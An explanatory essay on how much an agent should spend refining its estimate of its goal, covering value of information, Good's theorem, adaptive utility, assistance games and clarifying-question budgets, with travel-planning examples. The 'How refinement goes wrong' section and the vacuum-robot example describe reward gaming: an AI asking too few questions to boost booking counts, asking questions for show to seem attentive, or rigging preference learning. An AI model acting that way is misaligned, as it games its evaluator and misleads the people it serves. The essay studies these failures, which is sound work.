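# How much an agent should invest in refining its own measure of success

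## What is a measure of success, and what does refining it mean?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Few agents have direct access to their goal, so they work from an estimate of it, which they can spend time, money or computation improving before or while they act. Economists and statisticians have long asked how much of this effort is worthwhile, and the question now has practical importance for people who build AI systems.

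An assistant is planning a short holiday for a client who has asked for "nature". Its true objective is a trip the client will be glad to have taken, but it has only a rough idea of what that would be. To compare itineraries now, it needs a measure, or proxy, such as a score that awards points for parks, trails and sea views. Refining the measure means improving it, whether by asking the client a question, reading about her earlier trips, or thinking longer about what she said. Each of these uses up something, such as time or the client's patience.

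For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers, and had the travellers try two AI planning tools from 2024. One traveller ticked "nature" as an interest but found nothing in the results that he would call nature, and he guessed that the site counted beaches as nature. Another added "short trails" and got bike trails. The tools produced itineraries hastily, while the human travel agents treated the same vagueness as a reason to ask questions. One agent asks clients who mention "hiking" whether they mean easy or paved paths, or dirt tracks through mountains.

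### The basic terms

Utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. In *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) uses a gamble to set the scale. The best possible day has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the client values a certain museum day exactly as much as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best day and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the museum day has a utility of 0.7.

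Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the assistant thinks it 60 per cent likely that "nature" means mountains and 40 per cent likely that it means beaches. A mountain itinerary has a utility of 1 for a mountain-lover and 0.2 for a beach-lover. A beach itinerary has a utility of 0.3 for a mountain-lover and 0.8 for a beach-lover. The expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the mountain itinerary and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50 for the beach itinerary, so the assistant should book the mountains.

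The 60–40 split is its prior belief, the one it holds before new evidence. Now the client mentions that she has packed a swimsuit. If 60 per cent of beach-lovers would say so and only 20 per cent of mountain-lovers, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "beaches" from 40 to 67 per cent. Under this new, posterior belief, the beach scores about 0.63 and the mountains 0.47, so one remark has reversed the choice. The size of the shift depends on the assumption about how often each type of client would mention a swimsuit. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes a similar point about a robot that helps a person build one of several block shapes. How the robot's belief should change depends on the person's whole way of acting, as well as on the single action it observes.

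Before the remark, the assistant could have settled the matter with a plain question and then booked the right trip in either case, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The difference from 0.68 is 0.24. This is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Value-of-information theorems state the conditions under which it cannot be negative. The 0.24 does not include the query cost, which is the utility lost by asking. An assistant that asks whenever the gain exceeds the query cost, and otherwise books, follows a stopping rule.

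Computer scientists use a related set of terms. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a sequence of actions and observations a history, and defines a reward function as a rule that assigns a number to every complete history. A rule that gives 2 points for each hour outdoors and takes off 5 for a missed train gives 3 points to a day with four hours outdoors and one missed train. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, such as a 90 per cent chance of booking the museum after a forecast of rain. A reward model is a reward function that a program has learned from data, often from people's comparisons. If clients choose itinerary A over itinerary B 75 times in 100, a common fitting method scores A about 1.1 points above B.

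A reward function may be the true objective or only a measure of it, and the two can differ widely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's highest-scoring policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. An agent's chance of finding such a trick depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard it searches for options that score well. An assistant that compares three thousand itineraries applies more pressure than one that compares three. Armstrong and colleagues say that designers ordinarily start with a simple proxy, watch the agent find a behaviour that scores well but is not what they intended, and then amend the proxy. This is also refinement, but the designer does the work instead of the agent.

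### Three ways of being unsure about a goal

Sometimes the agent has the right formula but doesn't know one of the numbers in it. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed a theory of this case in the 1970s and called it "adaptive utility". Their consumer has a utility function with an unknown parameter and a prior belief about that parameter. She compares the satisfaction she expected from a purchase with the satisfaction she got, and updates her belief if they differ. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes trying unfamiliar goods as an investment whose return is information.

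In Houlding's formulation of the theory, θ is the person's "state of mind", the unknown fact about what she prefers, and u(d|θ) is the utility of decision d if θ is the truth. The adaptive utility of d is the average of u(d|θ) over her beliefs about θ. His main example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose the apple is worth 0.6 for certain, and the banana is worth either 1 or 0 with equal chances, so 0.5 on average. For a single lunch she should buy the apple, exactly as if the banana were known to be worth 0.5. For two lunches, she should buy the banana first. Two apples bring 1.2. A banana today brings 0.5 on average, and tomorrow she can choose knowing whether she likes bananas, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, for a total of 1.3. Uncertainty about her tastes affects what she should do only when what she learns can improve a later choice.

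The averaging works only if the candidate utility functions share a common scale, which Houlding calls being commensurable. Multiplying all of a utility function's values by ten doesn't change how it ranks options. But rescaling only the function of the shopper who turns out to love bananas in this way changes the averages to 5 for the banana and 3.3 for the apple, so she would now buy the banana even for a single lunch. The separate rankings don't determine a common scale, so an agent unsure of its goal has to judge how much is at stake under each version of the goal, as well as how likely each version is.

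Houlding also doubts Cyert and DeGroot's claim that the theory can explain fads in consumer products and the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between lotteries that no fixed utility function can produce. Houlding argues that the paradox has more to do with people not seeing what their choices imply, and that fads more plausibly come from real changes in taste. The theory has modest support as a description of shoppers. Erdem and Keane, whose work Houlding reviews, studied three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which buyers allow for what they will learn from trying a new brand fitted slightly better than one in which they consider only the next wash.

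An agent may also describe its options too coarsely to value them, even if no number in its formula is wrong. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and think they can either divide it or fight over it. When they look closer, they see that they had treated several ways of dividing it as one option, though they would value them differently. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one of these divisions gives both what they want.

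In London and Mohseni's model, the agent splits an act A into finer acts, "A in manner B1" and "A in manner B2", and can then choose between them. For example, the holiday client's assistant might initially value hiking at 0.5 and the museum at 0.7. It then divides hiking into a paved lakeside path worth 0.9 and a rough mountain track worth 0.1, with equal weight on each. The average is still 0.5, but the assistant can now book the path, which beats the museum. London and Mohseni require that the agent's present value for the coarse option equal the value it expects to give that option after refining. This reflection condition rules out an agent that already expects further thought to raise its opinion of hiking. They distinguish their account from Cyert and DeGroot's because the older theory treats the problem as estimating an unknown value parameter. That approach presupposes a complete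 list of possibilities, which their agent does not yet have.

Finally, the preferences may belong to someone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human and a robot that receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can observe. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward function, and only its belief about that function changes. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch the coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Because the human knows θ, the human can also teach the robot. Working as efficiently as they would alone is therefore not always the best thing the human can do for the pair, since a slower, more instructive demonstration may give the robot a better estimate of θ.

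Researchers now call such models assistance games. For years they covered only toy problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goal structures. Working beside a simulated builder, it cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the finished share of the structure from 71 to 80 per cent. Chatbots, by contrast, are usually trained to score well on a reward model learned from human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method gives the chatbot no reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants and discourages clarifying questions.

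Assistance games assume that the human knows θ, but the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed often did not. One said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Another had a sense of the hotel she wanted but didn't know how to express it in search filters. So a client may be unsure of her own tastes, or may not yet have drawn the distinctions that matter to her, and the assistant, which learns about them from her, is unsure too. Experienced travel agents have ways around this. One asks new clients about their most memorable trip. If a client describes a dinner in Paris, the agent concludes that food matters to them.

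### What refinement is not

Learning about the world is separate from refining a measure of success, though both can change a decision. One of the interviewed travellers moved her dates after learning about the whale-watching season, but her wish to see whales had not changed. Houlding distinguishes the "state of mind" from the "state of nature", which determines what a decision will lead to. For AI agents, the distinction affects where to look for information. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes that an agent question the user when plausible readings of the goal call for different actions, use its tools when the goal is clear but the facts are not, and otherwise act. In one failure it describes, the agent correctly asks about the user's preference but then asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up.

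The evidence is sometimes ambiguous. A client may have a dull day on the coast because they dislike coasts or because it rained.

Refinement also differs from coming to value something else. In adaptive utility, the agent's true preferences stay fixed and only its beliefs about them change. Houlding contrasts this with theories of "evolving" utility, in which tastes change with time or experience. London and Mohseni likewise model only how an agent specifies more exactly the commitments it already endorses. One way to tell the two cases apart is to look back at an earlier choice. If the client has refined her measure, a disappointing trip was a mistake by a standard that already applied to it, whereas the trip may have been right when she took it if her values have since changed.

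I̶n̶ people the line is less clean than in the models.

Sun and colleagues found that preferences often form during planning, as people look at examples and react to them. When people had no settled preference beforehand, there was nothing for the measure to approximate, and an assistant that offers the examples helps form the preference as well as discover it.

### How refinement goes wrong

An agent can act too soon on a bad measure of success. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models as travel planners. The strongest model overall scored 0.90 on the traveller's explicit requirements but 0.64 on softer preferences such as pace and comfort. Some pacing fault, such as a schedule too dense for that traveller, appeared in 99 per cent of its valid plans. The models could read the traveller's profile throughout, so they failed partly because they used the evidence they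 had poorly. Among the leading models, those that made more tool calls did not reliably produce better plans. In an older test, *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated travellers revealed their preferences only gradually and indirectly. Even the best models at the time uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of those preferences by asking.

The opposite failure is to keep refining after it stops helping. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the human's reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. If the robot's average estimate of θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, the mixed batch is best. Above 5/9, it should make only paperclips. Once the robot is sure that θ exceeds 5/9, it gains nothing by finding out whether θ is 0.7 or 0.8, because it will make 90 paperclips either way.

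Both failures appear in one experiment on coding models. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained models under different limits on the average number of clarifying questions per problem. Models with limits of 0 and 0.25 did worse than the untrained baseline. With a limit of 0.75, models succeeded more often on the first attempt and asked fewer questions than the baseline. Limits above 1.0 brought no further gain. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports that in customer service, a cap of one to three questions cut the burden on users by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward that agents earned with unlimited questions. Losing a tenth of the reward is tolerable when the query is about a parcel, but may not be when it is about a medicine.

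A crude stopping rule can keep an agent from asking too many questions but make it skip ones that matter. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) instructs a travel assistant to stop asking once there is a usable result, and not to raise matters such as budget or the intensity of the itinerary unless they directly determine the task at hand. This steers the assistant away from asking about pace, which is what the best planner in *Trip+* handled worst.

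Besides misjudging how much to refine, an agent may gain from getting the amount wrong. If the evaluator (the program, model or procedure that scores the assistant's work) counts finished bookings, the assistant scores better by asking too few questions. If it counts client satisfaction, the assistant may score better by asking questions for show. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that clarifying questions in themselves lead users to feel understood and to rely more on the answer that follows. Refinement is self-serving when its amount or direction suits the agent's score or convenience and does not improve decisions by the true objective. Direction matters because some learning processes are riggable, meaning that the agent can shift their expected result by its own actions. For example, a child might take career advice only from the parent who is sure to recommend the easier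 career.

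## Is it worth learning about one's own goals before acting?

In the holiday example, asking the client a plain question was worth 0.24 before subtracting the cost of asking. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that this kind of value is never negative, because under standard assumptions free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Good was thinking of facts about the world, such as a racehorse's chances. His argument also applies to facts about the agent's own goals, though some of its assumptions are harder to meet there.

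### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts how the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor could work out one probability of a win from the choice of jockey alone, and another from everything they know about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer to bet on the better-informed one. I. J. Good answered that an agent who looks at more evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses at once. Others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note from the 1920s and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 article about repeated bets.

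The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent can make a free observation with several possible results. For each act a and each result e, let g(a, e) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a once the agent has seen e. An agent that chooses now has to take the same act whatever the result would have been, so the most it can expect is

max_a Σ_e g(a, e).

An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result, and expects

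Σ_e max_a g(a, e).

For each result, the best act does at least as well as any act the agent might have fixed in advance. So the sum of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal only if the same act is best after every possible result.

Suppose a safe option is worth 10 to the agent, and an unfamiliar one is worth either 20 or 4, with equal chance, depending on the agent's own tastes. An agent that chooses now should take the unfamiliar option, for an expected 12. An agent that learns its tastes first will take the unfamiliar option when it is worth 20 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 15, so the information is worth 3. Now suppose the unfamiliar option is worth either 20 or 11. The agent is still unsure of its tastes, but the unfamiliar option is better either way, so the agent expects 15.5 whether or not it learns them first, and the information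 is worth nothing.

Evidence about tastes is seldom conclusive. In the earlier example, the unfamiliar option is worth either 20 or 4, and the agent might be able to try a free sample that gives the right impression 80 per cent of the time. A good impression raises the option's expected value to 16.8, and a bad one lowers it to 7.2, so the agent switches to the safe option, worth 10. The sample raises the average result from 12 to 13.4, so it is worth 1.4. If the sample is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the unfamiliar option is still worth 10.4 after a bad impression and the agent doesn't switch. Two independent samples of this weaker kind are worth 0.28 together, because two bad impressions lower the option to about 8.9, which is enough to make the agent switch.

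*The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, describes Ramsey's version of the theorem, in which weak evidence has no such threshold. Ramsey's agent adjusts a continuous quantity, such as how many days to spend at the coast. Its best choice shifts a little with every change in its beliefs, so any relevant evidence, however weak, is worth something. An agent with a few fixed options can ignore a good deal of uncertainty that would change what Ramsey's agent does.

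Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already has, by treating a check of its own records as another observation. An assistant with the client's old bookings on file should read them before choosing, if reading them takes almost no effort.

### An unknown reward function

Nothing in the proof depends on what the uncertain fact is about. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, carries the argument over to an agent that is unsure of its reward function. The agent has a probability for each candidate reward function R, and it chooses a policy π, whose expected total reward under R is V(π, R). If it will learn nothing more, it should choose the policy with the highest average of V(π, R) over the candidates. For a fixed policy, averaging the totals gives the same answer as averaging the reward functions first, so this agent should act exactly as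 if the mean reward function were its true objective. If it learns R before it chooses, it can pick the best policy for each R. Turner calls the difference between the two expectations the value of reward information:

average over R of [max_π V(π, R)] − max_π [average over R of V(π, R)].

This is again an average of maxima minus a maximum of averages, so it cannot be negative. It is zero if one policy is best under every reward function the agent thinks possible. Turner leaves open the general question of when it is small.

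Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, consider prenatal testing for Down's syndrome. Both tests in their model, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling increases it more, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. Clinicians had recommended testing to all women over 35, as if everyone had the same utilities. In the model, the best choice depended heavily on how a patient felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

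Chajewska and her co-authors start from a probability distribution over utility functions, which a clinic could estimate from earlier patients, and then ask the question with the highest value of information. Each question is in effect about whether the patient's utility for some outcome is above or below a threshold. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) also uses value of information to choose which question to ask a user before making a recommendation.

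Chajewska and colleagues also prove that the most useful threshold is always a value at which two strategies tie, at least when the utilities of different outcomes are independent. In the example with 20 and 4, the question to ask is whether the unfamiliar option is worth more than 10, and learning whether it is worth more than 3 would be useless.

People find such questions hard, and they make most of their mistakes when the threshold is close to their true utility. Those mistakes often do little harm, because when a patient's utility is close to the point where two strategies tie, the wrong strategy is nearly as good for her as the right one. Mistakes farther from that point do more harm, but patients' answers are more reliable there.

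### Refining an act by splitting it

Turner's agent and Chajewska's clinic both begin with a set of candidate utilities. London and Mohseni deal with an agent that has not yet drawn the distinctions its preferences depend on, like the arborist who has not thought about seeds. In their theorem, the agent is about to split A, the act it currently values most, into two finer acts, "A in manner B1" and "A in manner B2". It doesn't yet know what values u1 and u2 it will give them, or what weight q it will put on B1, but it has beliefs about all three.

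The theorem has two main conditions. The first, reflection, requires the present value of A to equal the expected value of q·u1 + (1 − q)·u2, which is the value the agent expects to assign to A after splitting it. The second, which London and Mohseni call refinement uncertainty, requires the agent to see some chance that u1 and u2 will differ. If both conditions hold and both versions have nonzero weight, the expected value of the agent's best act is strictly higher after refining than before.

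The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and strictly greater if the numbers differ and both weights are positive. Since u1 and u2 may differ, the expected value of the larger one is strictly greater than the expected value of q·u1 + (1 − q)·u2. By the reflection condition, that average is the present value of A, the agent's best option before refining. After refining, the agent can take the better version of A, or something better still, so it expects strictly more than before.

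For example, suppose A is worth 12 and the agent gives its two versions equal weight. The agent thinks it equally likely that both versions will turn out to be worth 12 or that one will be worth 16 and the other 8. A is worth 12 on average in either case, so the reflection condition holds. The best version is worth 12 or 16 with equal chance, which averages 14, so refining is worth 2.

The gain can be zero in Good's theorem but not in this one, because the agent has different choices. When the unfamiliar option was worth 20 or 11 depending on the agent's tastes, learning about those tastes was worth nothing. If 20 and 11 are instead the values of two equally weighted versions of the option, and the agent can choose either, splitting the option raises its value from 15.5 to 20. If the values are 20 and 4, learning about tastes raises the expected value from 12 to 15, while splitting raises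 it to 20 because the agent never has to fall back on the safe option.

The guarantee covers only the act that the agent already favours. Splitting an inferior act may achieve nothing. If the safe option at 10 divides into versions worth 11 and 9, the agent will still choose the option worth 12. Refining the favoured act raises the expected value, but the agent may still be disappointed, since both versions of that act may turn out to be worth 8. London and Mohseni call acting without refining "strictly dominated", but they prove only that it does worse on average. Decision theorists normally keep the term for options that do worse whatever happens.

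### When to stop splitting

If every further split meets the theorem's conditions, each one raises the expected value again, so an agent that could refine at no cost would never have a reason to stop. Skyrms raises the same difficulty for free information, since an agent that always waited for the next piece would never act. London and Mohseni avoid this by giving every refinement a fixed cost c and assuming that the expected gain shrinks towards zero with each refinement. The agent should then keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least c. If the first expected gain is below c, it should act at once.

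If successive refinements yield gains of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and each requires giving up 1, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 2.5. A third refinement would lose it 0.25. If each refinement required giving up 4, the agent should not refine at all.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption of shrinking gains, which fails for the weak samples. One sample that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would refuse to pay 0.1 for it. Yet two of them are worth 0.28, more than their cost of 0.2. Splitting an act can follow the same pattern when one distinction is useless until the agent has drawn another. For example, the arborist gains little from distinguishing two ways to cut the orange before noticing that its parts have different uses.

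The agent also has to estimate the gain from distinctions it hasn't thought of yet, and the theorem doesn't help with this. A baker who has made many deals may know from experience how often a second look turns up something better, but someone who has never bargained over an orange has much less evidence to use.

### Can the agent choose the version?

An assistant can distinguish a sunny trip to the coast from a wet one, but it can't choose the weather. After refining, it values the trip at q·u1 + (1 − q)·u2, where q is the probability of sun and u1 and u2 are the values of the sunny and wet trips. By the reflection condition, the expected value of this quantity equals the trip's value before refining. The strict gain therefore disappears, leaving only the gain from Good's theorem, which depends on whether refining might change the assistant's choice. Thinking about the rain may lower the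 trip's value enough that the assistant prefers the museum, or it may change nothing.

London and Mohseni acknowledge that an agent may be able to think of finer distinctions than it can act on. But their theorem defines the two halves of a split as acts, so it assumes that the agent can control which one it gets. In many real cases, the agent has only partial control. If two equally weighted versions are worth 20 and 4, full control raises the value from 12 to 20. An agent that gets the version it aims for three times in four can expect 16, which is half the gain. Distinguishing versions is therefore worth more effort when the agent can control which one it gets, and a designer deciding how much an agent should refine its measure of success has to consider what the agent can control as well as what it is unsure about.

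A further doubt concerns the weight q, the probability that A will happen in manner B1 if the agent simply does A. The present value of A is an average over its versions, as if chance decided between them. But an agent that goes ahead with A may notice the difference on the way and choose the better one. After agreeing to divide the orange, the arborist and the baker still have to decide where to cut it. If they will think of the seeds and the rind then, they don't need to think of them sooner, and dividing the orange was worth more than the average from the start. The theorem compares thinking first with never thinking, so it overstates the advantage of thinking first over thinking later, except where the first step is hard to undo, as with a non-refundable booking, or where the agent would reject an undervalued act for a worse one before starting on it.

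### Is the reflection condition reasonable?

Suppose a client values a hiking trip at 0.5 but is sure that after an evening's thought she will value it at 0.6. This violates the reflection condition and can leave her worse off. Today she would sell her place on the trip for the equivalent of 0.55, and tomorrow she would buy it back for 0.58, leaving her with the same trip but 0.03 poorer. If she trusts her later judgement, she can avoid this loss by valuing the trip at 0.6 now.

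Skyrms finds a similar condition behind Good's theorem. Suppose an agent asks itself how probable rain is, on the assumption that it will later give rain a probability of 0.7. If it regards the coming change of belief as learning, the answer should be 0.7. Skyrms calls this condition M and shows that Good's theorem holds whenever it does, whatever causes the change, even if the agent makes no new observation and simply thinks. So the theorem can apply to an agent that refines its measure by reflection. Condition M also limits reflection, because the present expected utility of each act has to equal its expected later value. An agent that is certain what value it will later assign to an act must therefore assign that value already.

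The condition is a poor rule for agents that have reason to distrust their later judgement. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but that gives him no reason to believe it now, and he is right to have himself tied to the mast. An agent that expects reflection to shift its values in a particular direction has to ask why. If it usually undervalues unfamiliar trips at first, it can raise its estimates by the usual amount at once, and the corrected values will satisfy the condition. If it expects long reflection to leave it favouring whatever is easiest, its later values are no better than its present ones, and it should neither adopt them in advance nor seek them out. London and Mohseni present the condition as a requirement on any rational agent, and they set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences. It seems more accurate to treat the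 condition as a test of whether the agent regards a particular process as learning.

Breaking the condition can also make useless refinement look valuable. Suppose an agent expects an hour's thought to raise its valuation of a trip by 2 without revealing different versions of the trip to choose between. If it subtracts the old number from the new one, the hour appears to be worth 2, yet it will take the same trip and enjoy it just as much. Another agent may expect thought to lower its valuation by 3 but let it choose a version that is better by 2. The same subtraction would lead it to refuse to think, even though thinking would improve its choice. Both agents compare a number from the old measure with one from the new. They need to value both choices by the same measure to find out whether refinement helps.

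Another weak point of Good's theorem is that the agent must be certain it will handle the evidence properly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent that doubts whether it will update by Bayes' rule can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. In the example with 20 and 4, suppose the agent might misread the answer and act on the misreading with full confidence. It would then take the unfamiliar option when it is worth 4 and the safe one when the unfamiliar option is worth 20, for an average of 7. If the agent expects to misread more than three answers in eight, it expects less from asking than the 12 it would get by choosing at once.

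### Dilemmas, zero-sum conflicts and bargaining

London and Mohseni extend their approach to agents with several values and no agreed way to weigh them. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness, while silence scores 3 and 6. Neither option is better on both values. But frankness might divide into a private talk, scoring 9 and 7, and a public remark, scoring 7 and 1. The private talk beats silence on both values, so the agent can choose between them without weighing honesty against kindness. London and Mohseni prove that refining has some chance of revealing an act like this, provided that the agent's beliefs already leave room for a range of such outcomes. This assumption is close to the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't show how often refining will resolve a dilemma.

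Their second extension covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player splits an act into two versions, whose payoffs shift by amounts that average zero. Sometimes both players do better with the same version, and the other version drops out of play. In expectation, the players' combined payoff at the best equilibrium rises above zero. The result doesn't apply to games such as chess and poker, whose rules keep them zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves. The theorem as stated rules out only perfectly opposed shifts, but the proof uses the stronger assumption that the two players' shifts are not negatively correlated. Because the result concerns the combined payoff, it doesn't guarantee that the player who splits the act will gain.

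The orange is an example from bargaining theory. Before the arborist and the baker refine their goals, they can only divide the orange as a single quantity, and each gets half. If one cares only about the seeds and the other only about the rind, separating seeds from rind doubles what each receives. The more alike their preferences are, the smaller the gain. London and Mohseni predict that each party gains on average from refinement under Nash's solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains.

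Their proof relies on the claim that this rule never leaves a party worse off when more deals become possible, which is false in general. Suppose the best available deal gives each side 8, and refinement adds a deal worth 9 to each and another worth 14 to one side and 7 to the other. The products are 81 and 98, so the rule picks the uneven deal, and one side falls from 8 to 7. The result may still hold on average for parties in symmetrical positions, since each is equally likely to get the 14. But a particular discovery can hurt one of them, so even a party to a friendly negotiation may have reason not to refine its goals further.

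### When free evidence does harm

Free evidence can leave a person worse off when other people react to it. Suppose a buyer can choose a safe option worth 10 or an unfamiliar one that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 4 after she pays the posted price. That price holds if she buys at once, which gives her an expected value of 12, but the seller can raise it if she stops to try the option first. If she tries it and visibly loves it, the seller adds almost 10 to the price, leaving her with little more than 10. If she dislikes it, she takes the safe option for 10. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that reactions to information can leave people worse off. Evidence about one's own goals is especially likely to have this effect, because other people can often use it to drive a harder bargain.

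Good's theorem can also fail when an act is evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a good predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, an agent values an act by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that act. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Suppose someone offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box before it chooses. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because doing so adds $1,000. Accepting the look is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent refuses.

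In causal decision theory, where only the effects of an act count, the agent agrees to look and Good's theorem holds. London and Mohseni work in Jeffrey's framework, and their theorem's reflection condition excludes such cases, because the agent now values the opaque box at $900,000 but expects to value it at only about $100,000 on average if it looks.

Observing something may change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, tells Abbott he knows it is dry because he just lit it. Asking about goals can have a milder effect of this kind. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the utilities people report depend on the order in which an interviewer tries different probabilities. An agent can treat the answers as noisy evidence if the order affects only what people report, but if it affects the preference itself, the agent has helped create the preference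 it was trying to measure.

Some failures come from the form of the agent's beliefs. An improper prior is one whose probabilities don't add up to one, such as a prior that treats every positive whole number as equally likely. Suppose an agent with such a prior considers two unknown numbers, m and n, and gives even odds that n is larger. A bet that wins 1 if n is larger and loses 3 otherwise has an expected value of −1, so the agent declines it. But once it learns m, whatever m is, it becomes certain that n is larger, because only finitely many numbers are not larger than m. The agent therefore knows in advance that a free observation will lead it to take a bet that it now expects to lose on. An agent whose probabilities over a finite list of candidate goals add up to one doesn't face this problem.

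Imprecise beliefs are harder to avoid. An agent may have a range of probabilities for something instead of a single one. Suppose it thinks a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, but its probability that it would enjoy the coast ranges from 0 to 1. A bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 1. Before the agent accepts, a reliable informant tells it whether "the coin landed heads" and "I would enjoy the coast" are both true or both false, or whether only one is true. If they match, heads is now as probable as enjoying the coast, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they differ, the probability of heads also ranges from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening dilation. A cautious agent that judges each bet by the worst probability in its range will turn the bet down after either answer, so it loses an expected gain of 1 by listening.

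Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as precise probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. Beliefs about one's own goals are often this vague, since few agents have the records of past choices needed to put a precise probability on what they want.

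## How much refinement is enough for a single decision?

Good's theorem applies to free evidence, but questions take time and patience, so an agent has to decide how many to ask before it acts. For some decisions, a short formula gives the answer. For others, the best number of questions jumps from none to several as the stakes rise, and an agent that considers one question at a time may never ask any.

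### Dividing a budget

Suppose the holiday assistant has to divide a client's budget among lodging, food and excursions. It spends a fraction f_j of the money on good j, and the client's utility is

Σ_j c_j log f_j,

where log is the natural logarithm and the weight c_j reflects how much she cares about good j. Doubling the spending on a good always adds the same amount of utility, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. C is the sum of the weights. It measures the stakes, because multiplying every weight by ten makes every mistake ten times as costly.

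The last dollar spent on good j adds utility in proportion to c_j/f_j. In the best division these ratios are equal, since otherwise the assistant could gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. That happens when each good's share of the budget equals its share of the weights, c_j/C. If the weights are 50, 30 and 20, the assistant should spend 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Call these true shares p_j. An assistant that doesn't know them has to spend according to estimates q_j, and the client then loses

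C Σ_j p_j log(p_j/q_j).

The sum is the relative entropy between the true and the estimated shares, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise.

With these weights, the client loses 0.5 if the assistant's estimates are 45, 33 and 22 per cent. If they are 40, 36 and 24 per cent, they are twice as far off and she loses 2.0, about four times as much. Small errors therefore do little harm, but almost leaving out a good causes a large loss. If the assistant spends 62, 37 and 1 per cent, she loses 43, and if it spends nothing on excursions, her loss is infinite.

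The assistant can improve its estimates by asking the client which of the three goods mattered most to her on some day of an earlier trip. Each answer has a price c (without a subscript, c is not one of the weights). Assume that her answers are independent and that she names each good with probability equal to its true share. The assistant then uses the proportions among n answers as its estimates.

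For small errors, relative entropy is close to half the sum of (p_j − q_j)²/p_j. The average squared error of an observed proportion is p_j(1 − p_j)/n. Dividing this by p_j leaves (1 − p_j)/n, and adding up over k goods gives (k − 1)/n, because the shares sum to 1. For large n, the expected loss is therefore about C(k − 1)/(2n), and the assistant should choose n to minimise

C(k − 1)/(2n) + cn.

The minimum is at

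n = √(C(k − 1)/(2c)),

where the expected loss from misjudging the weights equals the amount spent on answers. With three goods, C = 100 and c = 0.01, the assistant should ask for 100 answers. It spends 1 on them and expects to lose another 1 through its remaining errors.

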